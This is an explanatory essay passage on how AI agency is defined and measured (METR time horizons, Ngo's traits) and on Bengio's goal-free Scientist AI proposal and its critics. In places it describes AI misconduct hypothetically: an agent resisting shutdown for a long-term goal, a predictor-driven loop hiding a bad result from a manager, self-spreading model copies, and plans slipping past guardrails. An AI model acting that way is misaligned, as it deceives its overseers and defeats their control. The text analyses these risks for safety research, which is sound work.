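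A profile also describes a particular deployment of a model, since the same model can rate very differently once someone gives it tools, memory or a new setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a world model only in passing, when they say that access to outside knowledge lets an agent update its world model, which can raise the complexity of the goals it handles.

### Agents seen from inside

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asks instead what kind of reasoning would make a system goal-directed. Ngo's answer has six traits, each a matter of degree:

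- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best.
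- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

A system can have some of these traits and lack others. A very accurate model of physics might not include the system that runs it, and a question-answering program might consider only plans that solve one subproblem after another. Ngo considers a satnav slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around traffic.

Ngo's list of six traits is the closest of the standard lists to the combination view, because some of the traits depend on understanding the world. A self-aware system needs a world model that includes itself, and a system can't respond to distant effects that it doesn't predict. But Ngo treats intelligence separately and argues that highly intelligent systems won't have these traits unless their training selects for them. Even a system with all six traits might never seek influence if its goal were to remain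 subordinate to people.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the idea a mathematical form. The agent has a world model with two parts. One, p, gives the probability that each state of the world produces each observation. The other, T(z′ | z, a), predicts the next state, like P(s′ | s, a) in the usual notation. The agent also has a utility function u, which assigns a number to each complete history τ of the world. It then picks the policy π, its rule for choosing actions, that does best by its own model:

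π* = arg max E[u(τ)]

Here the world model supplies the probabilities used to calculate the average E. World understanding is the accuracy of p and T, the goal is u, and optimisation is the search for π*. Levine also describes an alternative from neuroscience, which starts from a world model too but defines the goal as a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe.

Ngo and Levine try to explain what an agent is. Companies and governments mostly want a routine way to score commercial AI systems, which neither the six traits nor the equation provides.

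### Abilities that could undermine control

Official bodies tend to list abilities that evaluators can test one at a time. The Singapore Consensus, citing the International AI Safety Report, lists these capabilities that undermine control: agency (acting and planning autonomously), evading oversight, persuasion, earning or seizing money and computing power, cyberattacks, and AI research and development. It assesses propensities separately. In July 2026 the Consensus judged that evidence for all these abilities was growing, but that the abilities were still insufficient for a loss of control.

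An earlier catalogue for writers of technical standards, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), groups the risks of agency under goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion. It treats autonomy in a separate appendix because it distinguishes acting without full human supervision from pursuing an objective in an environment. Aguirre includes goal pursuit in autonomy, so "risk rises with autonomy" can mean different things in the two documents.

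On these lists, agency is one ability among several. Grey and Segerie argue that agency isn't inherently risky but becomes dangerous when combined with other abilities. An agent that can deceive could run a long campaign of manipulation, and one that knows when people are testing it could behave differently during the test. This is also a combination view, but it pairs goal pursuit with specific dangerous capabilities rather than with world understanding in general, as the main version does.

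The difference is smaller than it looks, because the official lists include world understanding in applied form. Persuasion and evading oversight both depend on predicting people, including overseers. Testing these applications separately is practical, but if one improvement in a system's world model made it better at persuasion, hacking and evasion together, evaluators would record three apparently unrelated jumps.

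### Timing agents against people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurement of agentic capability. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. People who know the field, but not the particular task, attempt each task. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post about the method, explains that METR paid them extra for speed or success, and that they failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours.
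2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long.
3. The AI system attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds where it crosses 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

One can write the curve as

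P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and, for illustration, β is 1. The system then completes 80% of four-hour tasks, 67% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The hours are the person's, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for 16 hours, or that anyone can rely on it for two days' work.

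METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 2 hours for o3 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By May 2026 the longest horizon was about 16 hours, according to Levine. The longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and on METR's newer set of tasks it has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

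The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human time for all but five of those. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR revised its tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 16-hour horizon could then be from 7 to 37 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

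The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

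METR's newest results came out in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

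Levine describes the time horizon as a measure that tracks agency without defining goals or beliefs. But the same behaviour, Levine notes, fits many pairings of a world model with a goal. For example, a drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and with a faulty map it may set the pizza down on a busy road. Someone who sees only the pizza in the traffic can't tell whether the map or the goal was at fault. The time horizon doesn't capture this difference, because METR records whether the system completed the task and counts every success the same way, whatever produced it.

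### Whether the missing world model is a gap

Set against the combination view, the accounts look like this:

| Account | World understanding | Goal-directed optimisation | Generality | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Only long-range prediction | Underspecification, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Not listed | Directness of impact |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Not listed | Goal complexity | Listed | Autonomy and efficacy |
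| Ngo | Self-awareness | The other five traits | Separate from agency | Not listed |
| Singapore Consensus | Implied by persuasion and evading oversight | Part of agency | Spread over several abilities | Part of agency |
| Time horizon | Whatever the tasks require | Whatever the tasks require | Mostly software and research | Set by the test |

All five accounts include goal pursuit in some form. Three of them (Aguirre, Bengio and colleagues, and the Singapore Consensus) also include some freedom to act without human involvement, while Carlsmith does not. The Singapore Consensus lists "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent, so by that definition a company could make a system more of an agent simply by no longer checking its work. World understanding is the least represented of the three elements.

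Leaving world understanding out of an account of agentic capability is defensible. An agent can't reorganise a large program without predicting what each change will break, and small errors in prediction ruin long plans, so a long time horizon is already evidence of a good world model. If broad skill at pursuing goals requires a world model, as some theorems suggest, a separate entry would count the same thing twice.

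A test reveals only the understanding its tasks require. METR's original tasks all came from software engineering and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. An agent could have an excellent model of a code base but a poor one of the manager who might cancel the project, and the model of the manager matters more for loss of control. The results on judgement also support this distinction, since designing a useful evaluation requires knowing what other researchers need. They aren't conclusive, because developers also find it harder to train models on work that a computer can't check automatically.

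A time horizon also doesn't distinguish accuracy from persistence. Two agents could each complete half of all 20-step tasks, one by getting each step right 97% of the time, and the other by getting it right 82% of the time and retrying once after a mistake. METR sets no time limit for AI systems, so both agents would have the same horizon on its test. But if the first visible mistake would end a 20-step plan, the accurate agent would still succeed about half the time, and the persistent one only about 2% of the time.

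The omission does little harm when assessing what work an agent can do, but it is a real gap when assessing whether people could lose control of it. Two agents with the same score may differ in the ingredient that matters for control. Tests of persuasion and of evading oversight partly fill this gap, since they measure understanding of people more directly than coding tasks do.

### A coding agent with a day's work

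Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing service to a new database, a job that would take one of its engineers eight hours. The agent works on a copy of the code, and an engineer reviews the result before it goes live.

If the agent has a 16-hour horizon, its chance of finishing is 67% on the curve above. That is probably too high, because the company's engineer already knows the code, while METR's human testers are new to each task. If a newcomer would need 16 hours, the agent's chance is 50%. A manager can use this estimate when deciding whether to assign the job.

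On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the agent would get about 3 for autonomy, because it does most of the work alone but a person makes the critical decision. It would get about 4 for goal complexity, because it has to sequence and balance many subgoals. The closest published profile is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. These ratings help people decide how much supervision the agent needs, but they don't measure its chance of success.

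Ngo's traits are harder to apply. An agent that finds another way to move the data after a test fails shows some planning and flexibility. But the finished work doesn't show whether the agent's world model includes the agent itself, or how far into the future it cares about outcomes.

Now the company drops the review and lets the agent change the live service. The agent's time horizon and Ngo's traits stay the same. Its autonomy rating rises to about 4. Its efficacy should rise too, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, physical ones and ones where people carry out the agent's wishes. A live billing system that charges customers with nobody in between fits none of these. Chan and colleagues' directness of impact captures the change better.

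Suppose instead that the company keeps the review but swaps in a different agent. The old agent aimed to pass the day's tests, while the new one aims to keep the billing service healthy for the next five years. They deliver identical code, have the same time horizon and profile, and differ only on Ngo's trait of scale. Yet the argument from instrumental convergence implies that the new agent has much more reason to object to a plan to switch it off that evening. Of the three accounts, only Ngo's captures this difference, but it is also the only one without a standard way to score an agent. Experiments that measure goal-directedness directly are an attempt to provide one.

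## The view that pursuing goals is the dangerous part

Two coding agents can deliver identical work even if only one has much reason to resist being switched off. If that reason comes from the agent's goal, developers could try to build an advanced AI system that keeps all the knowledge but has no goals. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that, except by mistake, an AI system can do serious harm only if it has both the capability and the intention. Its capability will probably keep growing, so people have to control its intentions.

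Locating the danger in goals is consistent with the view that danger requires both understanding and goals. If both are necessary, a system that understood the whole world but pursued no goals would be safe. Bengio wants to build such a system. He would remove goals rather than understanding because a system without understanding would be useless. In a podcast summary, Robert Wiblin compares the proposed system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Unlike the weather model GraphCast, Bengio's system would also have to model people, institutions and AI systems like itself.

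### Why prediction might need no preference

Suppose a program estimates from a scan whether a patient has a tumour, and the evidence supports a probability of 20%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, 20% is the best answer. If developers give tumour cases double weight in the score, the best answer becomes 2 × 0.2 / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 33%. Bengio and colleagues say the double weighting gives the program a preference it didn't have before. Accurate prediction requires no preference because the evidence determines the answer.

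Language models can pick up goals from training on human ratings, and perhaps also from human text, which is full of drives such as self-preservation. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio set up to develop the alternative, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please people trains it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs. One mild result is flattery. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the more serious worries to the same source, which they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified.

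### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues proposed the alternative, Scientist AI, in 2025. LawZero has since added a first step, in which software sorts the training text into facts and claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating on a particular date that its product is safe. The system stores this as evidence that the company made the statement and treats the product's safety as a separate question. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements count as facts. Users can then ask what is true, whereas a language model would produce what a person might write.

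Next, a world model generates theories that explain the data through causes and effects. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data better and can be stated more briefly, and each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting probability. Suppose one theory of how a drug affects the liver takes 100 bits to state and another takes 103. The shorter theory starts out eight times as probable. If the trial data are four times as likely under the longer theory, the shorter one ends up twice as probable, at 67% against 33%.

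An inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is right. If the first theory implies a 1% risk of liver damage and the second a 40% risk, the machine should report 0.67 × 1% + 0.33 × 40%, or about 14%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1%. Real questions involve too many theories to average one by one, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly from synthetic examples that the world model generates.

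The design then tries to prevent a hidden goal from influencing the answers:

- **A single solution.** The data and the starting probabilities fix one correct answer to each question. An answer chosen for its effect on the reader would usually differ from the correct one, and training would treat the difference as an error. Questions with an impossible premise are the exception. A conditional probability divides by the probability of the premise, so here it becomes 0/0 and any answer fits. The system should therefore reject contradictory or extremely improbable premises.
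- **A world the AI doesn't affect.** Users can ask what would happen if, for example, someone deleted the system's answer unread. The answer then can't be a means of changing the outcome.
- **No persistent memory.** Each question goes to a fresh copy, and identical questions get identical answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs a lasting internal state to keep track of its goal and its situation.

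One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the software blocks the action. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models for this job. The guarantees would be weaker because those models have already learned to imitate people.

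*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an outside assessment, calls the proposal an architectural bet. If developers can use growing capability to produce better explanations instead of open-ended agency, they reduce the risk of deception and power-seeking. The bet also depends on the method working at scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on short theories in particular domains.

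### What the 2026 safety case establishes

The main result of 2026 is a mathematical argument for the safety of the component that answers questions, now called the Predictor. It relies on what Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. Developers fix the dataset in advance and never reward or select a version of the Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. This rules out choosing between two saved versions by checking which one's forecasts came true in use, because that could favour a version that caused its forecasts to come true. Later events may enter the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

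The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some Predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that fraction within a group. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most R times C. If R is one in a million, the chance is at most one in 100,000 when C is 10, but could be as high as 10% when C is 100,000.

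Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny and C is small, but they haven't measured either. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a plan has 20 harmful steps and random error lets each one past the guardrail with probability 5%. If the errors are independent, all 20 get through with probability 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. But if one misunderstanding made every step look harmless, the chance could be close to 5%. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful outcomes, although dangerous Predictors might share some feature that training favours by accident.

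LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, proposes experiments to test these assumptions. It also says the case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. The paper's other exclusions include malicious instructions hidden in a question and interactions between several Predictors. The paper lists requirements for sorting facts from claims but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The theorem therefore concerns a planned system, and a working one could fail to meet the theorem's conditions.

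Researchers at LawZero have also run an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they also learned to distinguish random noise from a disturbance that imitates dropout, a technique developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to recognise when it is in training, which is a problem for any argument that infers a system's behaviour in use from its behaviour in training. However, these models weren't Predictors, and being able to detect a disturbance is very different from being able to exploit it.

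### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

An oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, still affects the world when people act on its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that evaluating an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make events more predictable.

Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but 99% gets a better logarithmic score on average (−0.06, against −0.20 for 5%) because the outcome is more certain. An oracle trained on the scores of its published forecasts would learn to publish 99%, even if nobody had given it a goal concerning banks.

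Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive, since no score depends on what happens after publication, but it still leaves two correct answers to choose between. The 2025 design avoids the choice by asking about a world in which nobody reads the forecast, but the answer may then be wrong in the real world. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge if the published chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, which cuts the actual chance to 20%. Otherwise, the chance is 80%. The forecast for a world without readers is therefore 80%, but publishing it would cut the chance to 20%, and any other published figure would also be wrong.

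In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were published. Separate code then chooses one using rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, the code could pick the accurate forecast that does less harm. In the bridge example, it would publish about 50%, because that forecast has the smallest gap from the outcome, 30 points.

This objection applies to the design itself, because it arises even when everyone uses the system as intended. The reply works for the Predictor, but code that chooses a forecast based on the forecast's effects is steering outcomes a little, and somebody has to decide which effects it should favour.

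### Whether excellent prediction requires planning

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that excellent prediction requires steering, and they base this on how science works. Predicting the physical world well sometimes means discovering new physics, which means designing and running experiments. If a researcher is halfway through building an apparatus and finds that it needs stronger magnets, they have to change course. Even choosing what to think about next takes strategy, and Yudkowsky and Soares count all of this as steering.

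Bengio and colleagues reply that much of this work needs no agent. Their system would suggest the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories the most, and people would carry them out. Suppose two theories are equally probable. An experiment with a 90% chance of a positive result under the first theory and 10% under the second yields about 0.53 bits of information on average. One with chances of 60% and 40% yields about 0.03 bits. The system can rank the first experiment higher without running either, and a person can notice that the magnets are too weak.

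This doesn't entirely remove the danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a search for informative experiments could favour tampering with the source of the information. They propose excluding such tampering from the experiment and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it describes. People also work slowly, so a developer in a hurry would be tempted to let the system run its own experiments.

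Choosing what to think about is harder to hand over to people. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, to help the Predictor answer a question. This is a form of optimisation, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a good predictor has to search. But searching for a useful argument differs from searching for a useful action in the world. However, the Predictor's model, unlike a chess engine's, would include shutdowns, so its safety depends on training that keeps the search aimed at explanations.

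*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to doubt that a predictor would remain only a predictor. One commenter objected that the essay imagines an agent already locked in a box and told to predict, whereas developers fit a model to past observations. The reply was that the best-fitting model is likely to choose its outputs by their consequences, because systems that do so are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

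Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to work against hidden goals. A hidden goal that adds 10 bits to a theory makes it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable before any data are considered. Planning a takeover would also take computation away from the network's predictions. But the penalty decides the outcome only if the extra machinery doesn't improve the predictions. If those 10 bits made the data 2²⁰ times as likely, the longer theory would end up 1,024 times more probable than the shorter one. The system has to model planners, since people are planners, but it doesn't follow that the best model of a planner must itself plan to change the world.

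This is the most serious objection to the design, because it would apply even if everyone asked careful questions and nobody misused the answers. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed the concern that an optimiser hidden in the Predictor's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such an optimiser would either reveal itself in its explanations or have to keep up a rare pattern of coordinated errors. Their argument again depends on the values of C and R, which have not been measured.

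### When a classifier of chess moves becomes a player

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Bengio and colleagues' announcement of their 2025 paper thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. For example, a network trained only to classify chess moves by quality becomes a player as soon as somebody labels its outputs as "moves".

Relabelling also needs a rule for using the ratings. A program that always picks the highest-rated move plays to win, and changing the rule to pick the lowest-rated move would make it play just as hard to lose. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the preference for winning is in the rule. This supports Bengio's distinction, but it also shows that little code separates a good predictor from an agent. The distinction is less clear for a network trained to copy a strong player's moves, because the player's aim has already shaped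 every example.

Another commenter defended the proposal by arranging training methods on a spectrum:

- At one end, developers train a system on a company's share price over several years, while it takes many actions each second. A competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent.
- Much further down is the training of present language models by reward, over shorter tasks that are less closely tied to the outside world.
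- At the other end, the score depends directly on the system's outputs, whatever those outputs go on to cause. An agent could still emerge by accident, but nothing has selected the outputs for their effects on the world.

The first commenter accepted the spectrum and called the direction promising, but expected the proposed protections to break down at superhuman capability.

Another commenter argued that because agency is useful, a system trained at the safer end may need more computing power to reach the same ability, such as curing cancer, and that the extra computing power may bring agency back. The commenter imagined developers drawing a network's weights at random until the network predicted well, and doubted that people would consider this safer than ordinary training. This procedure is close to the definition of R, the fraction of dangerous systems among random ones with similar scores.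 If the doubt is justified, R may not be tiny.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. As with a language model, a surrounding program can supply the goal. The program queries the Predictor about what an agent would do next, carries out the answer and adds the result to the next query. The Predictor's lack of memory doesn't prevent this, because the program keeps the record.

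Suppose a company uses this loop to finish its six-month search for a battery material. The program asks the Predictor how an agent determined to finish the search would handle an approaching budget meeting. The correct answer may be that the agent would hide a bad result from the manager. The program would then hide the result, even though the Predictor only answered the question correctly and does not have the goal of finishing the search.

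Using an oracle doesn't always make it an agent. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a worrying agent selects its outputs to cause an outcome, so its outputs must depend on how people plan to respond. Suppose a user asks which of two bridges is stronger and always does the opposite of what the answer suggests. An agent that has the goal of getting the user onto the first bridge will recommend the second, whereas an oracle will name the stronger bridge regardless of what the user plans to do. (This sets aside self-fulfilling forecasts.) The battery program isn't an oracle by this test, although the Predictor inside it is.

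Someone who builds such a loop without a guardrail is misusing the design, and Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this would take security measures and laws as well as technical protection. But agents are also an intended use. *AI Safety* describes an agentic program that might propose installing a software patch, with the Predictor forecasting the consequences. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, would be a good starting point for safer agents, and LawZero is now working on agentic extensions. The safety case doesn't cover those agents, so the objection applies to some of the systems that people would use, though it doesn't affect the argument about the Predictor.

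### Dangerous answers from a system that wants nothing

In all these arguments, the danger comes from a goal, either in the Predictor or in the program around it. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* attributes the danger to optimisation itself. The essay describes a very capable language model that has no wants or memory and cannot think coherently for more than about ten seconds at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

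The model has no hidden plan. Its training made it good at finding effective answers, and a script that calls a capable model many times is an effective answer. If the user ran the script, it might crash or order too many paperclips. In the essay's worst case, one copy of the model detects that the copies are badly coordinated and writes code to fix this. The programs spread across the available computers and improve one another until they form an agent that skilfully pursues paperclips, although nobody trained the model to create one.

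The story undermines the assumption that a system without goals will produce only harmless answers, because an agent may be the best answer to an ordinary request. But it doesn't show that optimisation is dangerous when nothing pursues a goal, since the script has a goal from its first line and, according to the essay, agents would probably do the final damage.

Scientist AI is less exposed than the model in the story, since its basic output is a probability and it wouldn't produce a script unprompted. But a user who wants a plan has to generate candidates and pick the one with the best predicted result. Bengio and colleagues recognise that choosing highly rated plans could have much the same effects as reward maximisation, and that a hard goal may push the search towards loopholes in the safety rules. Searching harder also makes it more likely that a dangerous plan gets past the guardrail,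 even if the guardrail is just as accurate. Suppose it misses one dangerous plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent. If the search generates 100 dangerous plans, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. With 10,000, the chance is above 99.99%.

A stricter limit would block more of the dangerous plans, but also more of the useful ones. The essay's objection therefore applies to any version of the design that searches hard for the best answer, even when the user means no harm. It is much weaker against a system that estimates the risk of a single plan a person has already written.

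Leaving out goals still helps. In the essay's main version of the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. The essay concedes that declining would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the script run. A company that automatically ran thousands of the model's answers a day would have no chance to decline any of them.

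## The views that place the danger outside the AI system

Two views of AI risk start from human decisions, such as a company's decision to run a model's answers automatically, with nobody checking them. The first holds that people can supply the goals and the strategy that an AI system lacks. The second holds that the harm a system can do depends on its access and on the institutions around it. Both deny that you can tell how dangerous a system is from its world understanding, goal-directedness and generality alone.

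### When a person supplies the goal

Carlsmith describes a single AI system that has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Some critics agree that such a system would be dangerous, but think catastrophe could come earlier, from a system with advanced capability alone, because people can already plan and understand power.

Their main example changes a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In the original, an AI system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It plans well and understands its situation, and it decides to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In the modified version, the machine is extremely good at the tasks it receives but can't form a strategy of its own. A person who wants power makes up for this:

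1. The person writes step-by-step plans that use what the machine does well.
2. When a plan reaches a point that needs strategic judgement, the person decides.
3. The person hides the operation from anyone who might interfere.
4. The person uses the machine on a larger and larger scale.

Everyone else permanently loses any say over the future, as in the original, and the person may well kill them if that makes control easier. A more realistic version replaces the lone villain with an intelligence agency. Its AI system is superb at hacking, manipulation and strategic analysis, while its staff decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. The critics compare this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet had no aims of its own, and people spent years on the planning and intelligence work behind it. It did only limited damage, though,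 so it's weak evidence that this kind of harm could become permanent.

In the modified case, the agency's system still has most of its world understanding, because it needs an accurate model of people and institutions to manipulate people and analyse strategy. It lacks only the initiative to use that understanding. The case therefore counts against the claim that a catastrophic AI system must have its own goals, but not against the claim that it must understand the world.

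Somebody controls the machine throughout, so this is not a loss of control either. But the combination view fails as a claim about AI catastrophes in general unless its supporters count that person as part of the system.

### Counting the person as part of the system

Supporters can point out that the person and the machine together have capability, planning and strategic awareness, so the list still describes what makes them dangerous. Critics answer that it matters in practice whether the person or the machine has each ingredient. Governments can use police, access controls and international agreements against people who misuse AI, whereas preventing an AI system from developing dangerous goals takes technical methods that nobody has yet perfected. A person can also direct only so many machines, and has to send instructions and move resources, which investigators may notice more easily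 than a plan inside a neural network.

Some invented numbers show how much this last limit could matter. Suppose a conspirator can make one strategic decision every five minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour day, and each copy of the AI system needs four decisions a day. One conspirator can then direct 24 copies, and running 10,000 copies takes 417 people. If each person has a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. If each copy instead plans well enough to need only one decision a month, four people can direct all 10,000, and the chance that at least one of them goes to the police falls to about 4%.

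An AI system's planning ability therefore makes large-scale misuse more dangerous too, even when a person chooses the goal. Sienicki and Sienicki left autonomy and strategic competence off their simplified list for misuse, which seems right when someone wants a recipe for a poison but not when they want to seize a country.

Another problem with counting the person as part of the system is that the claim would then apply to almost any weapon. A government with nuclear missiles also combines understanding, goals and the means to act, so the claim would no longer explain anything specific to AI. The critics do think AI differs from older weapons. A pathogen causes one kind of harm, while one AI system could help with research, propaganda and hacking, and copying it costs almost nothing. The point about copying is strongest for models that anyone can download, because a company that keeps a model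 on its own servers can still turn customers away.

Developers have improved AI systems' planning alongside their skill at particular tasks, and the models that lead in software and research can also work through long tasks by themselves. This weakens the critics' claim that superhuman skill at particular tasks might arrive well before reliable planning, leaving a period when only human misuse was a serious threat. Even so, solving the problem of AI systems with bad goals wouldn't solve misuse. A system that did whatever its user wanted would also help malicious users, so developers would still have to make it refuse some requests.

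### An agent in separate parts

Dividing the work between one person and one machine is only the simplest arrangement. A more general proposal splits agency into goals, awareness of the situation, planning, and the ability to carry plans out. Someone making tea wants a cup of tea, knows where the kettle is, decides to go downstairs and has hands to fill it. People already share these parts out among themselves:

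| Arrangement | Goals | Awareness | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client and coach | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| Patient who follows a doctor's advice at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| Employer and website builder | Employer | Shared | Shared | Builder |
| Author of a will and its executor | Author | Executor | Executor | Executor |
| Modified paperclip case | Power-seeker | Mostly power-seeker | Power-seeker | Machine |

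AI systems could fill any of these roles. A navigation app already plans routes to whatever destination its user chooses. Separating these roles could make AI safer, because people can inspect what passes between the parts and test each one alone. It also seems possible to plan for a goal without having it. For example, a homeowner who wants better locks can work out how a burglar would get in.

Planning and awareness are difficult to separate cleanly, partly because training might give the planner a hidden goal. Good agents also make plans to improve their awareness, for example by looking in the cupboard, so the two work better when they develop together. Passing every relevant fact from one part to another also takes time, and something important may get lost.

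This proposal creates a problem for any rule based on inspecting one product at a time. Suppose one firm sells a planner, another sells a service that monitors a company's affairs, and a third sells software that sends emails and makes payments. A customer who connects them and types in a goal has built an agent, although none of the firms sold one. Under Aguirre's liability scheme, each firm could argue that its product lacks one of the dangerous properties, because the properties are combined only when the customer connects the products.

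### General capability without a general agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the whole of advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described how AI could become superhuman in every field as a growing collection of separate services, which would be general as a whole without any one system acting as a general agent. Some services would translate or design aircraft, and others would develop new services as customers needed them.

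In support, Drexler argues that if advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also automate the tasks that make up AI research. Advances can then lead to further advances while each finished product stays the same from day to day. A translation system, for example, needs no knowledge of how to build a better one, because a separate development process does that using data from many users.

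Translation is also Drexler's example of world understanding without danger. A superhuman translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task starts with one text and ends with another, and training that rewards both quality and efficiency would penalise computation spent on anything else. The orthogonality thesis, usually cited as a reason to worry, holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler points out that if this is true, a superintelligent system can also have a small, short-term goal for which money and survival are useless.

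This works well for translation. It is less convincing for a project that lasts months, such as the search for a battery material, because something has to keep track of the whole project. Drexler allows for services that coordinate other services, but a coordinator that pursued the project through every obstacle would have much of the goal-directedness the design was meant to avoid. If a person coordinates instead, the danger is the same as in the modified paperclip case. Drexler acknowledges both risks. He lists help for bad actors among the dangers of AI services and says that the conditions for avoiding accidental agent-like behaviour need more study. In the preface, he suggests that the harder questions may concern "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities".

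Supporters of the combination view doubt that companies will settle for separate services. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note that the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a person can, and argue that superintelligent AI would very likely be goal-oriented. Drexler, by contrast, expected that a general agent would offer customers nothing that a full set of services couldn't, and that competition would give companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI.

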